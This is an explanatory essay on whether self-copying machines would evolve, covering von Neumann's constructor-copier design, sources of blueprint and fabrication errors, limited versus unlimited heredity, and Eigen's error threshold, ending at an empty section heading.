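# Would self-copying machines evolve? Mutation, heredity, fitness and the growth of complexity

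## What self-copying machines are and why they might evolve

A replicator is a molecule, program or machine that makes copies of itself in a suitable environment. DNA is the standard example of a molecule. The simplest example of a program is a quine, a few lines of code whose only output is their own text. An example of a machine would be a factory that mines ore, refines it and assembles a second factory with the same equipment. In *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of their history of the idea, Taylor and Dorin find no theoretical obstacle to such a factory, only technical and economic ones, though most work on it is still at the concept or prototype stage.

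None of these things copies itself unaided. A DNA molecule needs the cell's enzymes to duplicate it, and a quine needs a computer to run it. Taylor and Dorin conclude that no system is truly self-reproducing, because copying always depends on both a structure and its surroundings. They therefore reserve the term "self-reproducing machine" for one that can collect and process its own raw materials and build a copy of itself within some defined range of environments.

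Copying is seldom perfect. If some altered copies leave more copies than the rest, a population of self-copying machines could change over generations much as populations of animals and plants do. The English writer Samuel Butler raised this idea in a newspaper letter in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

### Three conditions for natural selection

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the engineering literature, gives three conditions under which replicators evolve. The replicators must multiply. They must have heredity, meaning that offspring tend to resemble their own parent more than they resemble other members of the population. And heredity must be slightly inexact, so that the population contains variants. For natural selection to act, some of the inherited differences must also affect how long a replicator survives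 or how many offspring it leaves.

A hypothetical population of a hundred machines illustrates the conditions. The machines scavenge metal and build copies of themselves, and each wears out when it finishes building. Ninety-nine have short arms and build two copies each. The last has a long arm, so it reaches more metal and builds three. Fitness is the average number of offspring a variant leaves that can themselves reproduce, which is 3 for the long-armed machine and 2 for the others. If copies inherit their parent's arm length and the metal does not run out, long-armed machines make up 37 percent of the population after ten generations and 97 percent after twenty.

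Selection needs all of these conditions. If the machines only repair themselves and build nothing, the long-armed machine remains one in a hundred however much metal it gathers. If every new machine has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a long arm no matter which machine built it, there is no heredity. Long-armed machines still build three copies, but only about one percent of those copies have long arms, so the overall share stays at about one percent. If all hundred machines are identical and copy themselves exactly, after twenty generations there are about a hundred million machines identical to the first hundred. Machines might inherit a difference in paint colour faithfully, but because colour has no effect on copying, the share of each colour would change only by drift, which is change by chance in features that selection does not act on, or acts on too weakly to matter.

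The formose reaction, a set of chemical reactions that forms sugars, is a real example of multiplication without heredity. Its products speed up their own formation, but Freitas and Merkle, citing the biologist Szathmáry, note that it has no hereditary variants. The reaction can therefore grow, but selection cannot act on it.

Meeting all three conditions still guarantees very little. *From Idea to Reality*, a later chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, describes the experiments of Nils Aall Barricelli, who in 1953 became the first person to study artificial evolution on a computer. He had begun by hand on graph paper, with a strip of squares that could each hold a whole number. A number *n* copied itself *n* squares away, in one direction if positive and the other if negative. When two numbers would have been copied into the same square, the rules put a different number there as a mutation.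 The population adapted to its surroundings and settled into a stable state. Barricelli was dissatisfied because, he wrote, the numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". He got further only after he changed the rules so that a number needed the help of another number nearby to copy itself. Groups of numbers then formed that reproduced together, and among them he saw parasites and mechanisms of repair.

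### Von Neumann's design

Barricelli gave his numbers the ability to copy themselves and looked for complexity to develop. In his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann started with parts that could not copy themselves. He wanted to know how a machine could build another machine more complicated than itself.

Organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution some lines have become more complicated than their ancestors. Yet there is a plausible argument that a machine can only build machines simpler than itself. The builder must contain a complete description of the product, as well as the equipment to read the description and carry it out. That would make the builder more complicated than the product, so each generation should be simpler than the one before. Factories and their products fit this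 pattern, though living things do not.

Von Neumann made the problem precise by imagining a reservoir in which large numbers of elementary parts float. He asked whether someone could assemble these parts into a machine that, once in the reservoir, would build others exactly like itself. He thought about a dozen kinds of part would be enough. They must be chosen carefully, because the problem becomes trivial if the parts can already do too much, and the details become unmanageable if the parts are too small.

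Von Neumann's answer has four components. The constructor, A, builds any machine whose description it receives. He adapted this from Alan Turing, who had shown that a single computing machine can imitate any other if given its description, but the constructor produces a physical machine rather than a marked tape. The copier, B, duplicates any description and does nothing else. The controller, C, runs the other two in turn. The fourth component is the blueprint, the stored instructions that a replicator uses to build its offspring and copies into them. It too consists of elementary parts, strung together like a tape, and it describes A, B and C. It is usually written Φ(A + B + C). One cycle goes as follows.

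1. The controller starts the constructor, which reads the blueprint as instructions and builds a new A + B + C.
2. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it.
3. The controller inserts the duplicate into the new body and releases it.

The reservoir now holds two complete machines, each consisting of (A + B + C) + Φ(A + B + C), and each can begin the cycle again.

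This is possible because the machine uses the blueprint in two ways. A blueprint that described the entire machine, including itself, would have to contain a description of that description, and so on without end. Von Neumann's blueprint describes only the body, and the copier reproduces the blueprint for the offspring as a string of marks, without interpreting them. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that a quine works the same way, using one piece of its text both as a template and as the material that fills the template.

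Cells turned out to do something very similar. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* (Rocha, 2025) compare the constructor to ribosomes, which translate genes into proteins, and the copier to polymerases, which duplicate DNA. Von Neumann had the scheme about five years before anyone knew the structure of DNA. He was careful about the comparison, though, because he thought a natural gene probably contains only cues for building an organism and not a complete description of it.

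The design omits much that a real machine would need, including a fuel supply and a way to maintain itself against damage. Von Neumann worked out one version in detail, on a grid of squares that change state according to fixed rules. A single machine with its blueprint took up roughly 200,000 squares. His work showed that the idea of a self-copying machine contains no contradiction. The first computer implementation, somewhat simplified, appeared in 1995.

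### What happens when the blueprint changes

The scheme so far produces endless identical machines. To see how they could evolve, we can add a part, D, that has no role in copying, such as a drill or a sensor. (D is Rocha's letter for this part; von Neumann used F.) The blueprint becomes Φ(A + B + C + D), and every offspring has its own D.

Suppose the copier makes a mistake in the stretch of blueprint that describes D. The parent has already built the child's body from the correct version, so the child has an ordinary D but carries a blueprint for something slightly different, D′. When the child reproduces, it builds from the blueprint it carries:

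(A + B + C + D) + Φ(A + B + C + D′) → (A + B + C + D′) + Φ(A + B + C + D′)

The grandchildren have D′ in both their bodies and their blueprints, and so do the generations after them. The mistake has become a mutation, or inherited change. The line reproduces as before because A, B and C are intact.

If a machine's drill is bent but the machine's blueprint is unchanged, its offspring will have straight drills. Rocha writes that only changes in the blueprint are heritable, though Freitas and Merkle raise the possibility that a misshapen tool might pass its fault on to whatever it builds.

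A mistake in the part of the blueprint that describes the copying machinery usually ends the line. If it affects the copier, the child still works, because its parent built it from a good blueprint, but the grandchildren have copiers that do not copy. They can build new bodies but cannot give them blueprints, so those bodies build nothing. A fault in the constructor can do even more harm, because it may change how the machine reads every instruction, including the correct ones. Rocha compares this to changing the meanings of words in a language that other people are already using, and suggests that the same danger explains why the genetic code hardly varies among living things.

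Von Neumann wrote that such alterations act "lethally as a rule", which leaves room for exceptions. The design doesn't prevent a mutation from leaving the copier in working order, or from improving it. His point was that a self-copying machine can have regions where mistakes are survivable, and that D is the obvious one.

### The growth of complexity

The added part also answers von Neumann's question. His constructor can read a blueprint of any length. If a mutation lengthens the blueprint so that it describes a more elaborate D, the offspring will be more complicated than their parent, even though A, B and C are unchanged. The argument that machines can build only simpler machines leaves out this possibility. A builder needs a description of its product, but the description can be a separate object that changes without anyone redesigning the builder. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom *From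 Idea to Reality* quotes, saw biological evolution the same way, as extending the genetic instructions without having to redesign the basic biochemistry.

Von Neumann inferred that machines below some threshold of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build their equals or superiors. In his 1949 Illinois lectures, which Zhang and colleagues quote, he spoke of a "critical size" beyond which the building of machines by machines could become explosive "if properly arranged". He gave no figure for the threshold and had no exact measure of complication, which he described loosely as a machine's potential to do difficult and involved things. Zhang and colleagues propose the length of the shortest description of a self-reproducing machine as a modern measure, which would make the threshold a definite quantity.

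Copying can happen below the threshold, in things far simpler than von Neumann's design. He remarked in the same lectures that a growing crystal reproduces itself by any naive definition, and he proposed to count a process as self-reproduction only if it can also undergo inheritable mutations. *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* makes a corresponding distinction between limited heredity, where a replicator can take only a few heritable forms, and indefinite heredity, where the number of forms has no practical bound. A crystal has limited heredity, while a machine with a general constructor and a blueprint that can be any length has indefinite heredity.

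Later theorists often took self-copying itself to be the achievement and then had trouble saying why it was not trivial. McMullin's 2011 talk, *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, reviews their attempts. Arthur Burks, who edited von Neumann's lectures, required that a self-copying machine also be a general-purpose computer. In 1973 Herman met that requirement by attaching a general-purpose computer to something that copied itself as simply as a crystal does. In 1984 Langton suggested testing instead for separate processes for copying a description and decoding it, but his own example, a small loop of cells on a grid, passes that test and still looks trivial to McMullin.

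McMullin reads these theorists as working on Burks's problem rather than von Neumann's, which was how machines can construct machines more complex than themselves "in a general and open-ended way". A solution would be a family of machines, from simple to very complicated, in which every member can copy itself and mutations connect every member to the rest. Von Neumann's design supplies such a family, since any D can go with the same A, B and C. The historical record supports McMullin's reading, as *From Idea to Reality* reports that von Neumann regarded self-reproduction and evolution as a means of obtaining machines complex enough to solve hard practical problems.

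On this reading, the design shows that a path of mutations leads from simple machines to complicated ones, but not that a population would follow it. Some steps on the path might produce machines that copy themselves more slowly than their neighbours, and those machines would tend to die out before the next step came. McMullin calls the ability to self-copy necessary but not sufficient for Darwinian selection. A separate blueprint resembles DNA, but McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp write in *Who Needs Genomes?* that significant questions remain about the specific benefits of reproducing with one.

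### Copiers, evolvers and makers

Taylor and Dorin sort self-copying machines into three kinds, based on why people have wanted them. A standard-replicator builds a faithful copy of itself and has no other function. An evo-replicator can also evolve, because its copies vary in heritable ways. A maker-replicator manufactures goods for its owners as well as copies of itself. Proposed makers include plants that turn seawater into fresh water and machines that mine asteroids. They appeal for economic reasons, since the owners pay for only one machine and output grows as it becomes two, then four, then eight.

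Von Neumann's design is both an evolver and a maker, since D can be a useful tool and can also mutate. But most software projects try to get their replicators to evolve, while most hardware projects aim at makers. Hardware designers generally want safeguards against evolution, because they may lose control of a machine that acquires abilities of its own.

These labels describe what the designers intend, and a machine may behave differently. If a mining machine copies its blueprint with occasional errors, and some of the altered machines reproduce, then it is an evo-replicator whatever its owners intended. The worry about self-copying machines is largely about this case. The full argument has six premises.

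1. Copying is imperfect, so some offspring differ from their parent in ways that nobody intended.
2. Later generations inherit some of these errors.
3. Some of the altered machines still work and leave more copies than the rest.
4. This continues over many generations.
5. Cumulative selection, which is selection repeated over many generations, each starting from what the last one kept, then builds complex adaptations. A complex adaptation is a feature made of several interdependent parts that spread because together they raised fitness.
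6. Those adaptations serve copying alone, and no purpose of the people who built the first machines.

Each premise can fail even when all the earlier ones hold. Errors may be common but affect only the machines' bodies, not their blueprints. Blueprints may change, but only in ways that cripple the offspring. A better copier may appear but spread for only three generations before the ore runs out or the owners switch everything off. Machines may also adapt without becoming more complex, as Barricelli's self-copying numbers did. And if people decide which machines reproduce, as breeders do with dogs, complex adaptations need not serve only copying.

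## Where copying errors come from

The first premise is that copying is imperfect. A copying error is any unintended difference between a replicator and its offspring, whether or not later generations inherit it. In a machine of von Neumann's type, errors can arise when the copier duplicates the blueprint, when the machine's software malfunctions, or when the constructor shapes and joins the parts.

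A digital error changes something from one definite state to another, as when a 0 becomes a 1 or a bolt is missing from its hole. Other errors are gradual, such as a shaft that is slightly too thick. Digital copying can be perfect because a copied 1 is identical to the original, but Freitas and Merkle note that exact physical duplication, down to the quantum level, is evidently impossible. The useful question for a machine's body is therefore how large the errors are.

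### Errors in the blueprint

Suppose a machine keeps its blueprint in DRAM, the main memory of most computers, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. If the charge leaks away or a stray particle disturbs it, the bit can flip. The copier then copies the wrong value along with the rest of the blueprint.

Measured error rates vary enormously. *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, a 2009 study of Google's servers, found 25,000 to 70,000 errors per million bits in every billion hours of operation. At that rate, a blueprint of a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, would have an error every 14 to 40 hours. *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays* (Boixaderas, Bartolome and colleagues, 2024) examined two computer clusters in Barcelona. The larger, a supercomputer, had one error per megabyte every 440,000 hours, or about one every five months for the same blueprint. The smaller, a prototype with memory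 designed for mobile devices, had a rate that would give the blueprint 23 errors an hour.

The errors behind these averages are heavily clustered. More than 8 percent of Google's memory modules had an error in a given year, but most had none. One defective cell can also produce the same error repeatedly, and the test program on the Barcelona prototype could count it again each time it checked the memory. *Corrigendum to* *A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* (Beigi, Cao and colleagues, 2024) instead counts the underlying faults. It reports 72 per billion chip-hours for one manufacturer and 96 for another, so a machine with 18 such chips would develop a fault every 66 to 88 years. About 77 percent of the faults affected a single bit, and the others affected several, sometimes a whole row or column of cells. Most self-copying machines in a population would therefore probably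 store their blueprints without error for years, while a few with bad memory introduced many errors.

Boixaderas and colleagues found no sign that cosmic rays, which engineers often blame for flipped bits, affected either cluster. Both clusters were about 100 metres above sea level, under the whole atmosphere, so the result may not hold on the Moon. The supercomputer also had error-correcting codes, which use extra stored bits to find and reverse mistakes. The codes corrected 4.5 million errors and failed on 71. At that failure rate, the billion-bit blueprint would have one uncorrected error about every 26,000 years.

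The blueprint must also travel from parent to offspring, and it can be corrupted on the way. Partridge (2020) used a rate of one bad transfer in 121 to estimate that scientists at the US Department of Energy unknowingly receive up to 40 million corrupted files a year. He guessed that the true number was lower, but only because scientists do so much checking of their own. Liu, Kettimuthu and colleagues (2018) likewise concluded that corruption is "not negligible" in large transfers.

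File transfers can lose or repeat data as well as flip bits. GridPP's *File Integrity Testing*, a guide for a British computing network used in particle physics, describes files that arrive cut short. Most often the receiving computer creates the file but the transfer never starts, leaving it empty. If a connection drops and the sender resumes from the wrong place, a section may go missing or arrive twice.

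Deleting one bit can do more damage than flipping it. Suppose a machine reads its blueprint three bits at a time, and the blueprint begins 101 110 001. If the first bit is deleted, the machine reads 011 100 01, and every later group is also shifted by one bit. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, describe the same error in DNA, called a frameshift. Whole sections of DNA can also be lost, duplicated or reversed.

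### A blueprint of a billion bits

If the copier gets each bit of an L-bit blueprint wrong with probability R, independently of the others, the average copy contains R × L errors. The fidelity, or share of copies with no errors, is approximately e^(−RL).

Ellery and Eiben, who are designing a machine that would copy itself from lunar materials, give three values for the error rate R. A rate of 10⁻⁶ is typical of spacecraft communications, 10⁻⁹ is routinely achievable in space systems, and 10⁻¹⁵ is desirable. They chose 10⁻¹⁵ because, across about a million machines, any given bit would then have about one chance in a billion of being copied incorrectly.

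In their plan, each machine builds two offspring per generation for 13 generations. The parents keep working, so the population triples each time. Ellery and Eiben put the final total at about two million, though tripling one machine 13 times gives 1,594,323. With a blueprint of 10⁹ bits, the results are:

| Errors per bit | Average errors per copy | Copies with no error | New errors across the whole plan |
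|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | practically none | 1.6 billion |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 37 percent | 1.6 million |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000001 | 99.9999 percent | 1.6 |

The 37 percent figure applies to a single round of copying. Each machine copies the blueprint it received, including any errors, so errors accumulate down a line of descent. At an error rate of 10⁻⁹, if every altered machine could still reproduce, the average machine at the end of the plan would carry nearly nine errors. Only about 1,300 of the 1.6 million machines would have the founder's exact blueprint.

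At an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, the entire plan has about a one in five chance of running without an error. Two thirds of the copying happens in the last generation, when an error would affect only one machine, but an error in the first generation could reach a third of the final population.

The calculation assumes that errors occur independently. If they come in bursts, as many memory faults do, the same average rate produces more perfect copies and a few badly damaged ones. Storage also adds errors. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) considers self-copying space probes that take 500 years to fly between stars. At the Barcelona supercomputer's error rate, a billion-bit blueprint would collect about 1,200 errors during the flight. Error correction would reduce this to about a one-in-fifty chance of any error.

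Living things fall within the same range. Ellery and Eiben put the copying error rate of human DNA at about 1 in 10⁸ per base (one letter of the genetic text). Geneticists usually give that figure for a whole generation, from parent to child, which takes many rounds of DNA copying. A child inherits about six billion bases, so it carries around 60 new errors. A billion-bit blueprint copied with the same error rate per bit would have about ten. Spacecraft links are typically about a hundred times less accurate than human heredity, but engineers can routinely make links that are about ten times more accurate than heredity.

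### Errors in software

A self-copying program is its own blueprint, so faulty memory and bad transfers affect the blueprint directly. The Mozilla engineer who posts as gabrielesvelto reported in early 2026 that about 25,000 of the 470,000 crash reports from the Firefox browser in one week showed signs of a flipped bit. When users ran a short memory test after a crash, it found one hardware fault for every two crashes that the engineer had attributed to flipped bits. These figures suggest that flipped bits regularly reach running programs on ordinary machines, but they don't give an error rate per copy. The reports also come from volunteers, and faulty computers crash more often than others.

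Processors can also miscalculate without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta (2025) reports roughly one such fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the bit flips that worried engineers earlier. Some faults appear only with particular data, or at a particular temperature or voltage, and others only after months of wear. In one case, a single miscalculation made rows disappear from a set of results. Simple copying needs little calculation, but a program that compresses or encrypts its offspring before sending them gives a faulty processor more chances to corrupt them.

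If the power fails while a program is saving its offspring to disk, the interrupted write may leave a file containing the beginning of the new version and the remains of whatever was there before. Faulty updates come from programmers rather than hardware, so how often they happen depends on how carefully the programmers test. They can also spread much faster than a bit flip, which begins in one copy, because every machine that installs a faulty update can get the same unintended change.

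Some programs build their offspring from instructions instead of copying themselves directly. A program might send its source code, the text that programmers write, to another computer, which turns it into a working program. If that computer uses different conversion software, the offspring may behave differently from its parent even though the source code arrived intact.

Training a new AI model from its parent's recipe leaves more room for error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes silent corruption as a failure that has emerged as the training of large language models has grown. According to the web page *Silent data corruption*, Meta reported six cases in 54 days of training on 16,000 processors, and Google saw one every week or two. These figures include only the cases that someone noticed. Meta explains that when a wrong result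 falls within the normal range, training can treat it as correct, and engineers may take weeks or months to see the effects. A digital error can change the model gradually, by slightly shifting the values that determine its behaviour. A language model that writes out its successor's instructions can introduce errors without any hardware fault, because it chooses words partly at random.

### Errors in fabrication

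A machine can build a flawed copy of itself even from a perfect blueprint. Kowald points out that cutting, weighing, soldering and welding all have limited accuracy, and that the resulting errors can build up "without a single bit being changed" in the machine's computers.

Tools wear, so a machine's tenth offspring may have rougher bearings than its first. Materials also vary. The lunar machine of Ellery and Eiben needs permalloy, a magnetic alloy that is 80 percent nickel, and a batch with too little nickel would have different magnetic properties. Such variation could directly affect the machine's behaviour because its controller is an analogue neural network, a circuit whose behaviour depends on the exact strength of its connections. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that they want those strengths fixed so that the machines cannot learn, but also need to adjust them to compensate for variations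 in manufacture.

Misplaced and missing parts are digital errors. No self-copying factory exists yet, so the best available estimate of how often they would occur comes from conventional factories. The six-sigma standard of quality control, which Ellery and Eiben cite as a hallmark of such factories, sets a target of no more than 3.4 defects per million opportunities. At that rate, a machine with a million parts, each with one opportunity for a defect, would still contain three or four defects. Every part also has dimensional errors. A common tolerance for machined metal parts a few centimetres long is about a tenth of a millimetre, and precision work can be ten times finer.

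Whether these small differences add up depends on how the machine measures. Suppose each machine copies its own measuring rod for its offspring, with a typical error of a hundredth of a millimetre. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and after 100 generations the typical rod is off by a tenth of a millimetre. If every rod is a hundredth of a millimetre longer than the one it was copied from, the error after 100 generations is one millimetre. But if each machine checks the new rod against something it did not get from its parent, such as the wavelength of a particular light, the errors do not accumulate.

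Freitas and Merkle describe a classification by the researcher Luksha that separates these cases by comparing each machine with both its immediate parent and the machine that started the line. If each machine's rod differs from its parent's by only a hundredth of a millimetre, the rod can still differ greatly from the original after many generations.

Kowald thinks that accumulating copying errors could eventually stop a population from reproducing. He compares this with cells, where ribosomes also make the proteins for new ribosomes. In mathematical models of this process, the error rate settles at a stable level if the ribosomes are accurate enough, as they normally are in living cells. Otherwise, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins.

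His model of a space probe assumes that each generation works 95 percent as well as its parent, and that copying slows as the machinery deteriorates. If S is the share of the original function that remains after n generations and T is the number of years needed to build the next probe, then:

S = 0.95ⁿ

T = 425 / (S − 0.1)

Building a copy takes 500 years in the first generation, about 1,600 in the twentieth and nearly 15,000 in the fortieth. After 45 generations, less than a tenth of the original function remains, and copying stops.

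Kowald assumed the 5 percent loss for illustration, though any constant loss would eventually stop the copying. He accepts that engineers could in principle build a probe accurate enough to avoid the decline, but doubts that they would. Greater precision means more inspection equipment, more rejected parts and slower copying, while the probes' owners would care mainly about nearby stars that they might live to hear from. That reasoning is less persuasive for a lunar factory, whose owners need the later generations to do most of the work. With a 5 percent loss per generation, the thirteenth would work only about half as well as the original machine, so the factory's owners would have good reason to make the copying more accurate.

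### What random changes usually do

Many errors have no effect because they fall somewhere unimportant. gabrielesvelto notes that a bad bit crashes a program only if something important is stored there, such as an instruction. In a blueprint, a harmless error might fall in a comment for human engineers. The genetic code gives living things some similar protection because it has 64 three-letter words for only 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Any word that begins with UC codes for serine, so changing its third letter makes no difference.

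When an error does affect the machine, it usually does harm, because the parts have to work together and far more changes spoil the fit than preserve it. Freitas and Merkle add that designed machines may be especially fragile. Every living thing descends from a long series of organisms, each of which worked despite its small mutations. Engineers can change many parts at once, so they can arrive at a design from which no single random error leads to another working design. Ellery and Eiben also say that most mutations are dysfunctional, but neither work measures the proportion for machines.

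Even a very small proportion of useful changes could matter if there are enough errors. If one error in 100,000 produced a machine that copies itself faster, the lunar plan would include about 16 such errors at a rate of 10⁻⁹ errors per bit, and almost certainly none at 10⁻¹⁵.

A change is more likely to leave a working machine if it alters a quantity but not the basic arrangement. Suppose the blueprint stores the length of an arm, 1,000 millimetres, as a 16-digit binary number. A single-bit error in the last digit makes the arm 1,001 millimetres long, which probably doesn't matter in practice. A single-bit error in the second digit makes it 17,384 millimetres long, and the machine may be unable to lift it. A duplicated section of blueprint might give a machine a second drill, which would add to the machine's building time but need not stop anything else from working.

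An error that removes a limit can be more serious, because a machine may copy itself just as well without it. Ellery and Eiben suggest a counter that stops reproduction after a set number of generations, modelled on the limit to how often many animal cells can divide. If the blueprint stores a limit of 13 as an eight-digit binary number, flipping the first digit changes it to 141. The altered machine and its descendants would behave like the others until the thirteenth generation, then keep reproducing after the others stopped. Ellery and Eiben would therefore store several copies of the limit and use the value that most of them share.

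*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) considers the loss of a different restraint. Its probes gather raw materials and can recognise one another. If an error damages only a probe's ability to recognise its own kind, it may begin to take other probes apart for materials. Designers might program probes to stop gathering when their recognition becomes too faulty, but linking gathering to recognition might make a single mutation more likely to affect both. The paper recommends keeping the two systems independent.

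## Which errors are inherited

The second premise is that later generations inherit some errors, which matters because only inherited errors can contribute to evolution. In a machine of von Neumann's type, whether an error is inherited depends mainly on whether it is in the blueprint or in the body.

### Blueprint errors and body errors

A bent or worn drill normally affects only the machine that has it, but a flipped bit in the blueprint is passed on to the machine's descendants until another error reverses it. Error-correcting codes can catch the flipped bit, but if the machine recalculates the code's extra bits from the altered text, that text will pass every later check.

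In software, whether an error is inherited depends on what the program copies. A program that copies itself from the computer's working memory will pass on an error there, but one that copies the file it started from won't, because the error disappears when the program stops.

In some designs, every error in a machine's body is heritable. Freitas and Merkle describe machines, proposed by Richard Laing, that inspect their own bodies and build what they find. If one of them had a short drill, its offspring would have short drills too, and might start out with their parent's wear. By contrast, a worn machine that builds from a separate blueprint can make offspring in better condition than itself.

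### Faults that spread without the blueprint

A fault in a machine's body can also affect what it builds, but the fault is inherited only if it causes the same fault in the offspring. Usually it causes a different one. A machine with a loose shoulder joint might fit its offspring's drills crookedly, but crooked drills do not cause loose shoulder joints in the machines the offspring build, so the original fault is not passed on.

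Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher whom Freitas and Merkle quote, says that an error in a robot arm might make the arms it builds "more likely to have the same error, even with an unchanged blueprint". The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make normal proteins of the same kind misfold too, without any change in DNA. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a microscopic robot arm that fails to pick up one carbon atom. The atom belongs in the matching arm of the next device, so that arm lacks it and fails in the same way.

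Neither of them had an actual machine as an example, but biology has a close parallel. Ciliates are single-celled organisms covered with tiny beating hairs. Szathmáry, in *The evolution of replicators* (2000), describes ciliates in which some of these hairs, with the structures at their base, face the wrong way. These ciliates' descendants inherit the reversed hairs even though the genes are unchanged, apparently because the cell uses each old structure as a scaffold for the new one. Prions can cause disease, but Szathmáry reports that yeast has put one to use, which makes the cell read past the signals that normally mark the end of a protein.

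So the second premise does not depend entirely on the blueprint. But a prion changes only how a protein folds, and the protein's sequence still comes from a gene. Similarly, Phoenix's arm could pass on its one fault, but everything else about the next arm would still come from the blueprint.

### Few variants or many

Nobody appears to have counted how many heritable faults a machine could have. There are probably few, because each must leave the machine able to reproduce, cause the same fault in the copy, and go undetected in inspection. Phoenix's arm has two heritable states, faulty and sound. Ten such faults, each present or absent independently of the others, would allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds of machine.

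This is limited heredity, like a crystal's. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1997), in *From Replicators to Reproducers*, argued that life depends instead on indefinite, or unlimited, heredity. Zachar and Szathmáry (2010), in *A New Replicator*, classify heredity as limited if the population has more members than there are possible stable forms, and as unlimited otherwise.

Ellery and Eiben's lunar plan ends with about 1.6 million machines. Ten self-perpetuating faults, each present or absent, would allow about 1,000 kinds of machine. That is some 1,500 machines for every possible kind, so heredity would be limited. A blueprint needs only 21 bits to have more possible forms, about two million, than there are machines. For a billion-bit blueprint, the number of possible forms has about 300 million digits.

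The test depends on population size, so 21 self-perpetuating faults would also count as unlimited heredity among the lunar machines. But they could not sustain evolution for long. If each fault's effect does not depend on the others, selection can make at most 21 improvements before every fault is in its better state. A blueprint allows far more changes, and it can also grow longer.

In a comment that Freitas and Merkle report, Phoenix questions whether such heredity must stay limited. Szathmáry's argument covers replicators that keep their form by settling into one of a few stable states, but Phoenix replies that offspring need not have the same set of stable states as their parents. For instance, a faulty arm might develop and pass on a second fault that a sound arm could not, and so on without end. This is possible in principle, but Phoenix gives no worked example, and each new fault would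 have to perpetuate itself and leave the arm usable.

In machines with a separate blueprint, faults like Phoenix's could probably support a few steps of selection, but not the long series that complex adaptations need. Yudkowsky adds that these faults would hardly speed up copying. A single fault could still be serious if it disabled a limit on reproduction.

### Why inheritance has to last

Some body errors are matters of degree, and these can fade over generations. Suppose the blueprint specifies an arm 1,000 millimetres long, but each machine also uses its own arm as a guide, so its offspring inherit half of any deviation. If a machine's arm is 16 millimetres too long, the arms of the next four generations will be 8, 4, 2 and 1 millimetres too long.

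Now let selection favour long arms. In every generation, the machines that reproduce have arms 1 millimetre longer than the average of their generation. If offspring inherit a share *r* of their parents' deviation from the blueprint, and *x* is the population's average deviation in millimetres, then the next generation's average is:

r(x + 1)

The average arm's deviation from the design settles at r / (1 − r) millimetres, where r is the fraction of a deviation that offspring inherit. If they inherit half, the average arm never gets more than 1 millimetre past the design, however long selection continues. If they inherit 80 percent, the limit is 4 millimetres, or four generations' worth of selection. At 99 percent it is 99 millimetres, and there is no limit only if offspring inherit the whole deviation.

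*No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* applies the same reasoning to companies. Companies compete, sometimes fail and occasionally spin off new companies that may resemble them. But much of a company's character comes from its senior people, who cannot be copied into a spin-off. Yudkowsky argues that if a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, no more than about four generations of selection can accumulate, because the effects of earlier selection have been lost.

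Genes last long enough for complex adaptations to evolve. By Yudkowsky's figures, a gene that gives a 3 percent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, and then a second gene that depends on the first can arise. A complex adaptation needs many such steps, and each earlier part must still be there when the later ones appear. Any single bit of a digital blueprint can easily last that long, since with one error per billion bits copied, it survives for about a billion generations on average. It is harder to preserve a billion such bits together.

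### The error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen calculated how long a blueprint can be before copying errors overwhelm selection. He was studying the first self-copying molecules, but the calculation applies to any string of symbols.

Let *L* be the number of symbols in the blueprint and *u* the chance of miscopying each one. Suppose the best blueprint leaves *s* copies for every copy that any other leaves. If *s* is 2, it copies itself twice as fast as the others.

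1. The share of its copies that contain no error is (1 − u)ᴸ, or approximately e^(−uL).
2. For every copy that a rival leaves, the best blueprint therefore leaves s × e^(−uL) perfect copies.
3. It keeps its place in the population only if this number is greater than 1.
4. Taking logarithms gives the limit:

L < ln(s) / u

If the best blueprint copies itself twice as fast as the others and the copier gets one symbol in a hundred wrong, the limit on the blueprint's length is 0.693 / 0.01, or about 69 symbols.

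The best blueprint's share of the population starts to fall well before the limit. If *Q* is the share of perfect copies, the best blueprint settles at a share of (*sQ* − 1) / (*s* − 1). In the same example, it makes up 81 percent of the population when it is 10 symbols long and 21 percent at 50 symbols. At 70 symbols it disappears. It still copies itself twice as fast as its rivals, but more than half of its copies contain an error and so become rivals themselves. The population then drifts from one set of blueprints to another, and selection can no longer keep it near the best one.

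For the error rates in Ellery and Eiben's work, the limits are:

| Errors per symbol | Longest blueprint if the best copies twice as fast | Longest blueprint if the best copies 5 percent faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 690,000 | 49,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 690 million | 49 million |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 690 trillion | 49 trillion |

At an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per bit, a billion-bit blueprint is slightly too long for selection to preserve, even with a twofold advantage. Improving accuracy is more effective than copying faster, because halving the error rate doubles the maximum length, while faster copying would have to raise the best blueprint's advantage from twofold to fourfold to do the same. Computer simulations of HIV support the relationship between error rate and length. In *Stochastic Simulations Suggest that HIV-1 Survives Close to Its Error Threshold*, the highest error rate the virus could tolerate fell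 almost exactly in inverse proportion to the length of its genome.

Eigen's result created a puzzle about the origin of life. Without enzymes to correct errors, a self-copying molecule could be only about 100 symbols long, which is too short to contain the instructions for such enzymes. Designed machines avoid this puzzle because engineers can build error correction into the first one.

### What the threshold leaves out

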